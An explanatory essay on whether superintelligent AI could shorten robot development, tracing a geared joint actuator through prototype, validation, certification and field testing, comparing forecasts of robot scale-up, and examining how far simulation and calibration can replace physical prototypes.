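# Whether superintelligent engineering can shorten the building and testing of robots

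## What takes time between a robot design and a working product?

To turn an idea for a robot into a product that customers can rely on, engineers choose a concept, design the parts, build and test trial versions, prepare a factory, gather evidence that the robot is safe, and try it in real workplaces. For a new kind of robot, this usually takes well over a year. Some forecasters expect the time to fall to months with superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost all thinking tasks, including engineering design. Other writers, including engineers, reply that much of the process is physical work, which better thinking cannot remove. The two sides disagree about what takes up the time, and following one part from start to finish makes that easier to see.

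The part is a geared joint actuator, the unit that moves a robot's knee or elbow. It contains an electric motor, a gearbox, bearings, a position sensor and control electronics in one housing. The motor spins fast but with little torque (turning force), and the gearbox, or reducer, trades the speed for torque. A typical humanoid contains 20 to 40 reducers, according to Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*

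### One joint, from concept to customer

In the concept stage, a team decides what the robot must do, and the actuator's designers wait for that decision. Huang, Dong and Zhao (2026), in *Task-Oriented Co-Design and Optimization of Geared Actuators for Robotic Applications*, simulated a commercial humanoid and found that its hips and knees needed up to 103 newton-metres of torque for fast walking, 109 for climbing stairs and 139 for jumping. Walking also required higher joint speeds than climbing stairs. The team needs to catch wrong requirements at this stage, such as a torque requirement based on walking for a robot that also has to jump.

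Detailed design fixes dimensions, materials and tolerances (the permitted errors in each dimension). Many of these choices conflict. *RAIPAL* (2026), a paper on a humanoid arm, explains that pressing the gears more tightly together reduces backlash, the free play between the teeth, but increases friction. Huang and colleagues had to settle more than 20 linked variables. Reviewers then look for parts that collide, teeth that are too weak and features that no workshop can make. Suppliers can't start until the engineers release the drawings after this review.

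According to Machine Design's *How to Speed Robotic Prototype Timelines without Sacrificing Quality*, the manufacturer of the gears for the first prototypes currently has to review the drawing, obtain the steel, machine it, harden it in a furnace, grind it to its final size, coat it, inspect it and ship it. Meanwhile, other suppliers wind the motor and make the circuit board. Assembly has to wait until the last part arrives.

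A first prototype shows whether the idea works and how far the calculations were off. Huang and colleagues' prototype weighed 5.8% more than their model predicted, and its motor ran 12.1% slower than predicted without load. On a jumping test leg, it reached 0.84 metres, compared with the model's 1.008. The measured motor values and mass explained about two thirds of that shortfall, and the team attributed the rest to unmodelled effects in the gearbox, test rig and controls. The team had also updated its design method after choosing this design, so the prototype did not reflect the latest version of the method.

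Next come the validation builds, small production runs before launch. Shedletsky, in *Hardware engineers speak in code*, describes three of them from experience in consumer electronics:

- The engineering validation test (EVT) is the first build that combines the intended look and function, with the intended materials and manufacturing processes. It exists to find the design's remaining faults, and up to about 40% of the units may fail.
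- The design validation test (DVT) uses parts from production tooling, the moulds, dies and fixtures that make one particular part. It shows whether the finished design still works when the parts come from those tools.
- The production validation test (PVT) runs the line at full speed, and the company means to sell the units. Typical faults are a supplier who cannot deliver enough good parts and an assembly step that fails when workers hurry.

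Switching an actuator to production tooling can amount to redesigning it. Figure, an American humanoid maker, reports in *BotQ*, an account of its factory, that parts that once took over a week on a computer-controlled cutting machine now come out of a steel mould in under 20 seconds. To make this possible, Figure redesigned nearly every component of its previous robot. A cast housing, unlike a machined one, shrinks as it cools, so bearing seats that lined up in the prototype may no longer line up, and the actuator needs testing again.

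During these builds, companies also qualify their suppliers and processes, which means producing formal evidence that a part, process or product meets its requirements. Figure qualified hundreds of suppliers against inspection criteria for incoming parts and placed more than 50 inspection points along its lines. It also automated the greasing of its gearboxes, because a worker with a grease gun could not control the amount and position well enough. At Apptronik, another humanoid maker, test engineers calibrate and qualify actuators before they go into a robot. A bad batch of gears is far easier to deal with at that stage than inside a finished leg.

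Safety certification covers the whole machine, but depends heavily on the joints. A fixed industrial arm can usually stop safely by braking its joints and cutting the power. A two-legged robot that does this may fall on someone. Arms have an established safety standard, ISO 10218, whose 2025 edition The Robot Report expects to become mandatory in Europe around 2027. ISO, the international standards body, has only a committee draft for self-balancing robots. Novanta, a motion-component supplier that is helping to draft the standard, says work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would mean completion in mid-2028.

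The last stage is pilot use and field testing under real working conditions. Machine Design's *Humanoid or Not?* reports that Figure's previous robot worked for 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina and loaded more than 90,000 parts. Such trials are meant to find faults that are rare or slow to develop, such as a seal that lets in dust or a cable that breaks after 100,000 bends. Figure says that running more robots for longer exposed failures "invisible at a smaller scale", and it refers field failures to its engineers so they can revise the hardware.

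### Four uses of time

Developing the actuator takes four kinds of time. *Thinking* covers choosing the gear ratio, drawing the housing and working out why a tooth broke. *Machine processing* is the time a cutter, furnace or mould needs to change the material. *Waiting* is the time when no person or machine is working on the part because it is in a queue, on a lorry or awaiting approval. *Running a test* is the time the actuator spends turning under load so that engineers can see what happens to it.

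The time spent waiting for parts is easy to underestimate. Machine Design lists heat treatment as one of the largest causes of long prototype schedules, although the furnace cycle itself may be short. The weeks are spent on queues, transport, verification and waiting for a full batch, especially when the manufacturer sends the parts to an outside firm. *Accelerating Robotics at Software Speed* (Selvaraj and Kuosmanen, 2026) describes a similar delay in a robotics laboratory, where a replacement for a burned-out motor takes two weeks to arrive.

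Engineering jobs also spend much of their time waiting for someone to work on them. McManus (2005), in *Product Development Value Stream Mapping (PDVSM) Manual*, an MIT guide for aerospace companies, combined two sets of data. Researchers who tracked engineering jobs found them idle 62% of the time, and engineers estimated that 31% of their own effort directly added value. Together, these figures imply that a typical job receives useful work during about 12% of its calendar time, even though the engineers are busy all day. The estimate is rough, and it comes from aerospace, where work requires many reviews and signatures.

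If an AI did all the active work on such a job instantly but the queues stayed as they were, the job would still take 62% of its old time. If the AI also started every job the moment it arrived, most of the idle time could disappear too, except where the job was waiting for a part, a test result or an outside approval. Companies have removed some of this delay without AI. McManus reports that reorganising the flow of work typically reveals possible cuts of 50% to 75% in calendar time and at most 25% in engineering effort.

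### Why adding people or machines does not always help

Serial time is the calendar time taken by steps that must follow one another, however many people or machines are available. For example, a gear has to come out of the furnace before it can be ground, and adding more furnaces does not harden it faster. The critical path is the longest chain of dependent steps in a project, and it determines the earliest date the project can finish.

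Suppose, for illustration, that an actuator's gears take six weeks to arrive, its motor four and its circuit board three, and that assembly and testing then take another three. The critical path runs through the gears and lasts nine weeks. Getting the gears two weeks sooner would save two weeks, while getting the circuit board sooner would save no time. Any further gain from faster gears would also require a faster motor supplier.

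Teams shorten the path by overlapping steps, but this adds risk. Production tools typically take 12 weeks to make, according to *Why hardware products get delayed* by Instrumental, a company that sells inspection systems to factories. The safest plan is to order them once the design validation test is complete. Most teams instead order them at the end of the engineering build so that toolmaking and the next build happen at the same time, which works if the design is right.

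Suppose a life test near the end of the engineering build shows that the gear teeth are wearing away. The engineers have to find the cause, which may be the steel, the hardening, the grease or the shape of the tooth. If they need a wider gear, it needs a longer housing, which may no longer fit the leg. The new gears have to go through the whole chain of workshops again. The life test then restarts from zero, because hours run on the old gears are weak evidence about the new ones. Instrumental estimates that a critical fault of this kind adds six to nine weeks for an extra build, and at least two more if the team has already cut its production tools. It advises planning for one or two such faults in any programme.

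Some faults appear only after a robot has run for a long time, and the order of the stages makes it hard to find them early. In the engineering build, assembly takes a week or two, and reliability testing and other checks can then take up to three weeks. By the time these faults are found, other people have built on the design.

### How long the stages take

Published durations come mostly from consultants and suppliers and describe small products more often than robots. The table draws on Cad Crowd's *The Hardware Product Development Process* and LANPDT's *Hardware Startups*, both from firms that sell design services, and on Lee's practitioner's guide, *DVT, PVT, MP*.

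| Stage | Typical duration | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Concept and industrial design | 4–8 weeks | Cad Crowd |
| Detailed engineering | 6–14 weeks | Cad Crowd |
| First prototypes, several rounds | 4–12 weeks | Cad Crowd |
| Engineering validation (EVT) | 4–8 weeks | Lee |
| Design validation (DVT) | 6–12 weeks | Lee |
| Production validation (PVT) | 8–16 weeks | Lee |
| Tooling and first parts, partly in parallel | 8–16 weeks | LANPDT |

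Excluding tooling, the rows add up to between 32 and 70 weeks. The prototype row is probably too short. *Strategic styles of hardware product development could accelerate commercialization in cleantech startups* (Looney, Buscariolli and colleagues, 2024) reports a median of 19 weeks for each prototype, based on interviews with 55 leaders of hardware start-ups. Complex prototypes did not take longer than simple ones, which suggests that engineering difficulty did not set the pace. The team's way of working mattered more, with free-form exploration taking on average 35% less time than rule-based execution.

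Robot makers seldom publish figures for each stage, so comparisons between types of robot must rest partly on the work each one needs. An industrial arm usually has six or seven joints, a fixed base, a settled safety standard and suppliers who have made its parts for decades. A quadruped has about 12 reducers, as implied by the component figures of Denain and Rivière, and has to balance, so the unfinished standard covers it as well. Even so, quadrupeds reached customers years before humanoids did. Boston Dynamics began leasing its quadruped, Spot, when production was still in "the early tens of robots", The Robot Report noted at the time.

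Humanoids have more joints than other robots and a newer supply chain. The robotics company Figure found so few ready-made parts that it designed almost the whole robot itself, including the actuators. Novanta's *From Prototype to Production* claims that buying proven motion units can save a humanoid maker up to 18 months. Novanta sells such units, so its estimate is best read as an upper limit.

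Development times for humanoid robots vary widely, largely because they measure different things. Oitzman (2026) reports in *Humanoid takes seven-month path to HMND 01 Alpha* that the London start-up Humanoid took seven months to get from concept to a working wheeled prototype and five months for a two-legged one, compared with a usual development cycle of 18 to 24 months. Both were alpha prototypes, and the validation builds were still to come. Boston Dynamics introduced its electric humanoid Atlas in April 2024, tested it in a Hyundai car plant in autumn 2025 and presented the product version in January 2026, 21 months after the first showing. This followed more than a decade of research on earlier versions. The company aims to have Atlas working regularly in the car plant in 2028 (WBUR, 2026).

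### The question, stated precisely

How fast factories could make millions of robots from a finished design is a separate question. Denain and Rivière address it, assuming that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion. How fast robots can learn tasks is also separate, since it depends on data, training and practice as well as hardware.

The remaining question is how much a superhuman designer could shorten the time from a concept to a robot proven in the field. The critical path of that programme consists of thinking, machine processing, waiting and running tests. The total saving depends on how much of each the designer would remove and how many whole rounds of building and testing would become unnecessary. Thinking time is the obvious saving, but if it takes up 30% of the critical path, eliminating it shortens the programme by only 30%. Any larger saving has to come from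 the other three, for instance through a gear that doesn't need an outside furnace or a prototype that doesn't have to be built twice.

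## What do forecasters assume about superintelligent engineering?

Forecasters who expect a fast robot build-up seldom say how long design would take, and those who do expect it to be short. They allot most of the time to physical work, such as refitting factories and expanding production. They disagree about how quickly a superintelligence could get that work done, and about whether today's robots are good enough to start from. Several skip the stages between a first prototype and a proven product, because they either start with an existing robot or assume that a suitable one has already been developed.

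### A week to design, six months to build

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, drew the clearest distinction between design and execution in January 2025. He was discussing online with the writer Benjamin Todd how quickly companies could expand robot production. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, had started from the weight of the world's car output, about 135 billion kilograms a year. If a robot weighs 80 kilograms and converted car factories work at half their usual efficiency, they could reach roughly a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years. Without those factories, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years if production doubled every year.

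Todd's estimate applies only once robots can replace human workers, and he thinks today's robots barely have the dexterity of a toddler. Another participant objected that a kilogram of humanoid robot takes more processing than a kilogram of a car, and Todd accepted a factor of two to account for this.

Kokotajlo reached a similar figure for a world without superintelligence. He recalled that combat aircraft production in the Second World War grew about tenfold in the first year or two and then roughly doubled each year. He guessed that if humanoids were the main key to winning a war, output might grow tenfold a year and reach a billion in five years. Todd broadly agreed, but thought five years of tenfold growth was a lot to expect, since even wartime aircraft production had not quite matched that.

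Kokotajlo then added superintelligence and governments willing to waive regulations. In his account, the AI takes in two decades of data from companies such as Tesla, Ford and Boston Dynamics, plus the blueprints and prototypes of current humanoids. Within a week it produces a plan for refitting existing factories to make slightly improved versions of those robots at a million a year. Carrying out the plan takes six months. Production reaches about a billion a year within roughly a year of superintelligence, and by then most of the robots are much more sophisticated than today's.

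On these numbers, design takes up about 4% of the time before large-scale production starts, so eliminating design time would bring the date forward by one week. The forecast therefore depends mostly on how fast a superintelligence could run the physical work. Kokotajlo supported that part by analogy to how much faster SpaceX moves than its rivals. Todd found a further fivefold speed-up from superintelligence plausible, and his own article suggests two to ten times the historical pace.

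The week of design is also for a fairly easy task, because a slightly improved humanoid can keep most of its predecessor's layout, suppliers and test results. The work is more like moving a proven joint to production tooling than developing a new one, though even that can mean redesigning nearly every part, as Figure found. The six months would have to cover making the new tools, running the validation builds and fixing any faults they exposed. According to the practitioners' figures for small products, the design and production validation builds alone take 14 to 28 weeks. Six months would therefore be a fast but plausible schedule for one product in one plant, but Kokotajlo applied it to a hundredfold expansion in converted factories.

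Three months later, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario with more ambitious designs, produced by a superintelligence called Agent-5. By mid-2028, each of its many copies has done a century of thinking in six months, working about 200 times as fast as a person. In one of the scenario's two endings, the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI plans production. Agent-5 directs human workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, explaining every detail of how to build factories whose designs are "generations ahead". By the end of 2028, the zones are producing a million robots a month.

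AI 2027 goes from these designs to mass production without describing a prototype, a failed life test or a field trial. It does recognise some physical limits. Factories are converted about five times as fast as in the Second World War, a guess it calls very uncertain. Agent-5 has only a few months of real-world experience in most professions, so some people remain better at niche skills for a short period. New medicines pass through the American drug regulator faster than ever but still very slowly. Robot factories avoid this kind of delay because governments waive red tape in the special economic zones, so their shorter approval time is a political assumption rather than a result of better engineering.

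In an appendix on growth rates, Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that a fully robotic economy could reproduce itself in less than a year, and perhaps in weeks once the technology has improved. They base this on a rough calculation about Tesla's Shanghai plant, which probably weighs well under a million tons and makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year. The calculation concerns how fast factories can make a product that has already been developed, so it is a poor guide to how long the first good robot takes to develop.

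In a note added to its website in November 2025, *AI 2027* explains that 2027 had been its authors' single most likely year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the cognitive work people do. Their median estimates were somewhat later. This affects when the sequence would begin, but not how long they expect it to take.

### Forecasts that allow for delay

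Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, gives physical work a larger role in his 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he argues that robotics is now mainly a problem of machine-learning algorithms, since the hardware is close to good enough. He thinks automated AI researchers would probably solve that problem. In factories, AI would first take over from human managers and direct human workers, and robots would replace those workers soon afterwards.

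Aschenbrenner nevertheless accepts that robots might cause "a few years of delay". The delay would come from the remaining software problems, from testing in the physical world, which he calls fundamentally slower than testing in simulation, and from building the first robots before robots can build factories. He doesn't say how much of the delay each would cause. If testing accounted for most of it, his view of hardware development would be close to that of many sceptics.

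For AI research, he imagines about a million times more research effort than a leading laboratory has today, and expects it to speed up progress by about ten times. He considers this estimate conservative, and says the most important reason the speedup is so much smaller than the increase in effort is the limited supply of computing power for experiments. An experiment with a new gearbox needs steel, a furnace and a test rig in addition to computer time, which is all an AI experiment needs.

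Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar present as a rough research note, predicts that physical growth will accelerate later than AI progress because AI will take over physical tasks after cognitive ones. Physical tasks would come later because they are more varied and data about them is expensive to collect.

Physical growth would then also be slower. By their estimate, AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robot technology takes perhaps one to four years. A company can also run millions of copies of a powerful AI as soon as it is trained, but would need years to build millions of humanoid robots, even with a perfect design.

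The first stage of Davidson and Hadshar's forecast doesn't need new robots. AI directs human workers, who become about twice as productive. Better-run firms triple physical output, and former office workers moving into manual jobs double it again. Davidson and Hadshar round the resulting twelvefold increase to tenfold.

Some of that labour could make prototypes and run test rigs, but if output rose tenfold, the steps that must happen one after another would not go ten times faster.

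Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double in about a year at first, once robots can do the physical work. One of their two calculations compares the annual output of American manufacturing with the value of its buildings and machines. The ratio implies a doubling time of about two years, which they expect AI management to shorten. The other calculation assumes that a humanoid robot costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months, before they allow for the cost of new factories. Their appendix ends with a more cautious estimate of initial doubling times of a few years.

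Both calculations use today's physical technology, so neither includes the time to develop a better robot. Elsewhere in the note, Davidson and Hadshar write that some kinds of technological progress might not speed up until industrial growth is under way, because researchers will lack the physical infrastructure for experiments. If robot hardware is one of these, the first improved robots would arrive at closer to today's pace, and later ones would benefit from the new workshops and laboratories.

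### Are new robot bodies needed?

How much development a fast build-up requires depends on how useful today's robots would be with a better controller. If they would be useful enough, companies could start with existing products and improve them while production grows. Otherwise, someone would first have to take a new robot through the whole development sequence.

Kokotajlo thinks existing robots would be good enough to start with. In an interview summarised by Luisa Rodriguez, he imagines connecting today's most advanced robots to a data centre, where superintelligences control their movements as they weld, screw and build. Unskilled workers coached by AI might do some of the work until there are enough robots.

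Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, has made a more detailed case in a 2026 series on the "AI industrial explosion". He uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. His main result, described in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, is that such an economy would double roughly every year. He repeated the estimate in August in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026).

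In the fifth part of the series, Binder asks whether people with access to AGI would know which robots to build. AGI is a lower bar than superintelligence, so his assumptions about AI are more modest than Kokotajlo's. He listed the occupations that a self-expanding industrial economy would need, most of them in heavy industry, and classified their tasks by what a machine would require to do them:

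| What the task requires | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| No body, because it is remote work or no longer necessary | more than 50% |
| Operating a vehicle or other machine | 6% |
| Looking, measuring or inspecting | 8% |
| Movement and manual dexterity | 33% |

About half of the manual work in the last row is done in factories, where Binder thinks existing robot bodies are almost good enough. Industrial arms are already stronger and more precise than human arms, but they repeat programmed movements and cannot cope with much variation. An AGI could supply the missing judgement. For more delicate work, he points to recordings of people operating robots remotely. The operators have used grippers much simpler than a human hand to complete a wide range of household and tabletop tasks, which shows that the hardware can make the movements.

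Binder guesses that today's machines could not do a few percent of tasks, and that a larger share would be possible but awkward. He does not think factories would have to wait for better designs, because making enough robots would take several years in any case. During that time, engineers could deploy imperfect robots, learn from the AI operators what was going wrong and improve the next version. People would do the hardest jobs until the robots improved.

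If Binder is right, a company could begin expanding before it had a finished humanoid, and could work on later designs during construction. Much of the hardware development would then not add to the total time.

The weak point is durability. A remote-controlled demonstration shows that a robot can perform a task, but it is little evidence of how many times the robot can do so before a gear or cable fails. Binder acknowledges that reliability is hard to judge from choreographed videos and that frequent breakdowns would be a practical barrier, but he expects ordinary engineering to deal with the problem. That engineering includes life tests and field trials, which are among the slowest steps in developing a robot. Improving the design while production is scaling up is also risky, because a fault that takes a year to appear could by then be in every robot the factories have made.

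Lower requirements would shorten development. One participant in the 2025 discussion described a minimum robot for factory and construction work, which might need frequent charging, do some tasks at half speed and wear out after a year. Todd's cost estimates assume a robot that works day and night for three years, or about 26,000 hours. Engineers can gather evidence for a one-year life sooner than for a three-year life, so development time depends partly on how much durability the first customers demand.

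Hands are the most disputed part of a robot's body. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, argues that no robot hand has shown much general dexterity and that today's humanoids will not learn it. Human dexterity depends on touch, which uses about 17,000 receptors in the skin of the hand, and current training methods are not designed to reproduce it. If Brooks is right and the work needs human-like hands, better control software will not be enough. Engineers would also have to develop new sensors and skins, then show that these survive constant contact with tools and metal parts.

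Binder agrees that robot hands are far behind human ones, but argues that most factory work doesn't need hands as capable as ours. People with anaesthetised fingertips become clumsy but can still hold a full glass. People farm, weld and work in construction using split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and almost no sense of touch. Factories can avoid many of the remaining difficulties by mounting a tool directly on a robot arm or changing a part so that a simple gripper can handle it.

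He lists as exceptions that no machine can yet route a complete wire harness, the bundled cables that connect a product's electrical parts, and that robots struggle with connectors they have to find by feel. A humanoid factory would probably involve both tasks, since a humanoid has cables running to dozens of joints. But human assemblers could do this work for the first robots, as Binder suggests, and designers could choose connectors that machines can join more easily. Brooks's objection is therefore stronger against a robot that must replace people everywhere than against one built for redesigned factories.

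### From working prototype to mass use

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, expects the physical stages to take much longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he and Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, debate when AI systems could maintain and expand themselves and the mines, power stations and chip factories they depend on, with no human help. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

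Those dates cover much more than robots. His estimate for robots alone is more relevant here. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype with human-like abilities to at least 100 million affordable, easily repaired robots. That prototype would be far more capable than the alpha prototypes that start-ups now build in a few months, and producing 100 million robots goes well beyond a first proven product. His estimate includes both the remaining development and the growth of mass production, so a faster designer would affect only part of it.

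His main reason is that a prototype is far from being a product. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. Even a robot with excellent software would not be economical if it had to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor.

Timothy Lee also draws on the history of simpler machines. Six years before the interview, he visited a university where the company Starship delivered lunches with small wheeled robots. The hardware already worked well, and he expected such robots to spread quickly. Starship has grown since, but its robots are still not everywhere. He isn't sure why, but suggests a mixture of reliability work, maintenance costs and low profit margins. His other example is Waymo, whose self-driving software handled about 99% of cases a decade ago, though nobody could predict how long it would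 take to reach 99.99%.

These cases are good evidence that a successful demonstration is a poor guide to when a technology will be widely used. They are weaker evidence about superintelligent engineering, since human teams did the work in both. Low margins may have slowed Starship for reasons unrelated to design. Waymo's long delay was, by his own description, largely a software problem, and a superintelligence should save the most time on software.

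Cotra thinks that control systems hold humanoids back more than their bodies do. To test this, she would like to know why robots lack good hands. Engineers might already be able to build an excellent hand for $100 million but have no commercial reason to, or they might not know how to build one at any price. In the first case, the remaining work is largely to make a known design cheaper, while in the second it includes research and an unknown number of failed prototypes.

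Her 10-year forecast relies not only on humanoids but also on the possibility that AI might direct laboratory research towards tiny, partly biological machines that reproduce themselves. Timothy Lee accepts that a sufficiently capable AI would probably find some route, but thinks a new kind of technology could take decades to develop. The two also disagree about how much unwritten know-how AI systems would lack.

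Cotra and Timothy Lee agree more about which evidence to watch. Both would track how many humanoids are produced and how their physical abilities improve, and Lee puts particular weight on cost and ease of repair. He would expect faster change if cheap, reliable robots became common, even if their hands were poor, because companies could redesign other machines to suit them.

### The estimate that is missing

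The forecasts are hard to compare because they start from different robots and measure different intervals.

| Forecast | Design time | Physical work | Robot at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, January 2025 | About a week | Six months to a rate of a million a year | Current humanoids, slightly improved |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Not given separately | A million a month by the end of 2028 | New designs by a superintelligence |
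| Situational Awareness | Not given separately | Perhaps a few years of delay | Hardware close to good enough |
| Forethought | Left out | Number of robots doubles in about a year at first | Current physical technology |
| Binder, part 5 | Overlaps with production | A build-up of several years | Mostly existing bodies |
| Timothy Lee | Not given separately | 10 to 20 years to mass use | A prototype with human-like abilities |

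None of these forecasters estimates how many prototype rounds a new robot would need, how long each would last or how much life testing would have to follow. Even the most convincing forecast in the table therefore doesn't show whether a new humanoid could go from concept to field-proven product in six months.

Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho describe a wider version of this problem in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, published by the AI research group Epoch AI in July 2026. They complain that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but almost nobody works out how difficult particular technologies are to develop. Their main example is Cotra's prediction that a fast-developing population of superhuman AIs would probably invent things like molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Whether that is realistic depends on how difficult nanotechnology is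 to develop as well as how capable the AIs are.

Denain and Ho propose that researchers choose one technology and define it concretely, state their assumptions about the AI, and then estimate the time or resources needed. The assumptions would cover how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and which physical machines they can use. Denain and Ho could think of only one public example of this approach, Binder's work on energy. He designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in weeks.

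Some forecasters answer the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence by imagining a billion AIs, each at least as good as the top human experts, which is a simpler case. If these AIs could develop a technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. Applied to robots, this reasoning would give an upper limit on development time without any guess about what a superintelligence might invent.

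Denain and Ho also defend the method with past successes. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds required for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Denain and Ho admit that they chose favourable examples. This one also shows that proving something is feasible is very different from estimating when it will be built. The feasibility of a humanoid is less in doubt, so the useful estimate would be how many steps remain and how long each would take.

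In Epoch AI's production study, Denain and Rivière start after the robot has been developed, supposing that robots can already do most manual work. They use past industries, factory construction and the supply of components to estimate how fast output could grow, and they assume the engineers are human.

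## How far can simulation replace physical prototypes?

A simulation saves a round of building and testing only if it predicts what engineers would have learned from the prototype, and if they trust the prediction enough not to build the prototype anyway. BMW has reached that point for some crash tests, after about two decades of checking its models against real crashes. Robot makers can predict quite well how a leg will swing and how far a housing will bend, but they are much worse at predicting how much friction gears will have, when a cable will break or how long a glued joint will hold. How much a superintelligence could improve these predictions depends on why each one fails.

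### From a drawing to a prediction

To predict whether the aluminium housing of a knee actuator will crack when the robot lands from a jump, a simulation needs the housing's geometry, material data and boundary conditions. The geometry comes from the design file, and software divides it into a mesh of small blocks called finite elements. The material data give the stiffness of the aluminium and the stress it can bear. The boundary conditions describe how neighbouring parts hold and load the housing, such as which faces the bolts hold still and how hard the leg pushes on the others.

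Each block resists being deformed much as a spring resists being stretched. A program called a solver combines the equations for all the blocks into one large set, of the form stiffness × displacement = force, and finds the displacements at which all the forces balance. It then uses these displacements to calculate the stress in every block, and the engineer compares the highest stress with what the aluminium can bear.

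In a crash or a hard landing, the forces change too quickly for the solver to find a single balance between them, so it advances in very short time steps, calculating the forces, the resulting accelerations and the new positions at each one. Simulators of walking robots also advance in steps, but they usually treat each limb as a rigid body, so they track a few dozen joint angles instead of a whole mesh.

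A simulation's prediction can be wrong because the solver handled the equations inaccurately, for instance with too coarse a mesh. Engineers can find that error on the computer by refining the mesh and checking whether the answer changes. The prediction can also be wrong because the equations or inputs don't match the real part, for instance if the model omits pores in a casting or the slipping of a bolt. Refining the mesh doesn't fix this kind of error, and someone has to measure a real part to find it. Roboticists call the difference between what a simulation predicts and what the machine does the "reality gap".

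### Fitting the model to the machine

Calibration narrows the reality gap by adjusting the uncertain numbers in a model until it reproduces real measurements. In *Towards bridging the gap*, Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025) calibrated models of several legged robots at ETH Zurich. They hung each robot in the air, swung all its joints back and forth at rising frequency and recorded the joint angles. About 20 seconds of motion was enough to calibrate the model.

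They then ran 4,096 simulated copies of the robot at once, each with different settings, and used an evolutionary algorithm to search for the settings that best matched the recording. There are four settings per joint (inertia, damping, friction and an offset in the angle reading) plus one overall delay, or 49 in total for a quadruped with 12 joints. The search took 10 to 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

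Calibrating the simulation determined whether ANYmal, a 53-kilogram quadruped robot, could walk forwards. With a controller trained in the uncalibrated simulation, the robot lost control within about three seconds and a crane caught it. With a controller trained in the calibrated simulation, it walked steadily at about 0.85 metres per second, against a commanded speed of 1 metre per second.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes calibration as a form of Bayesian inference. The probability of a set of parameters given the recorded motion is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of that motion under those parameters. The recording can therefore help distinguish between candidate sets only if they predict different motion. Slow, steady rotation reveals a lot about friction but almost nothing about inertia, which matters only when the speed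 changes.

Some candidates fit the recording equally well, however long it is. Bjelonic and colleagues show that multiplying a joint's inertia, its damping and the two settings of its controller by the same factor leaves the motion unchanged, so even a superintelligence could not use the recording to tell those versions apart. The team avoided the problem by using controller settings it already knew.

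A calibrated model can also predict a robot's motion correctly from inaccurate physical values. On a test bench, the team's fitted inertia for a single hip actuator was within 2% of the calculated value without a load and within 15% with a weight attached. On the complete robot, the fitted inertia of a hip joint was about four times the expected value. The team attributes this to limbs with more inertia than the design files implied and to effects of the motor's firmware and rotor. The fitted value made the simulated leg move correctly, but an engineer who used it to choose a new motor would be misled.

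### What is hard to predict in a robot

Rigid-body motion is easy to simulate because the laws are exact and engineers can weigh the limbs. Elastic stress is also fairly easy, since the stiffness of a given metal varies little from batch to batch. The unmodelled effects, in the gearbox and elsewhere, that helped keep Huang and colleagues' test leg from jumping as high as predicted are harder to capture.

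Such effects are hard to simulate for different reasons. Sometimes engineers have the right equations but not enough computing power to solve them in detail. Sometimes nobody has equations that predict the behaviour reliably. And sometimes the equations are adequate but nobody has measured the quantities that go into them.

| Effect | Why predictions go wrong | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Friction in gears and seals | It changes with load, speed, temperature, grease and wear | Missing equations, unmeasured inputs |
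| Contact with floors and objects | Forces change abruptly and depend on fine surface detail | Unmeasured inputs, then computing power |
| Gear backlash | It depends on the true size of each tooth, which wear alters | Unmeasured inputs |
| Cable fatigue | Cracks start at tiny flaws, and the strands rub against each other | Missing equations, unmeasured inputs |
| Adhesives | Strength depends on cleaning and curing, and changes with age | Unmeasured inputs; missing equations for ageing |
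| Deformable objects | Cloth or foam can fold and touch itself in countless ways | Computing power, unmeasured inputs |
| Tolerance build-up | Small errors in many parts add together | Unmeasured inputs |

Superintelligence would help most where computing power is the obstacle, because it could write faster solvers and use existing chips better. It might also discover better laws of friction or fatigue if someone had already tested the relevant materials under the relevant conditions. It could not work out which pores a casting would have before a foundry poured it.

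Tolerance build-up shows why missing measurements matter even when the mathematics is simple. Suppose five parts sit end to end in an actuator, and each may be up to 0.05 millimetres too long or too short. In the worst case the stack is off by 0.25 millimetres. If the errors are independent and centred on zero, they partly cancel, and the usual statistical estimate is 0.05 × √5, or about 0.11 millimetres. But if all five parts shrink slightly too much during moulding, the errors add up and the worst case is the better guide. Engineers can't tell which estimate applies until the moulds exist and they can measure the parts.

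Marion and Fixson (2011) heard about this problem when they surveyed and interviewed 145 firms for *The Benefits and Pitfalls of Digital Design Tools*. One engineer recalled that suppliers used to receive drawings with dimensions and think about tolerances and fit. The engineer said suppliers now worked directly from the 3D models and the parts they made did not fit well.

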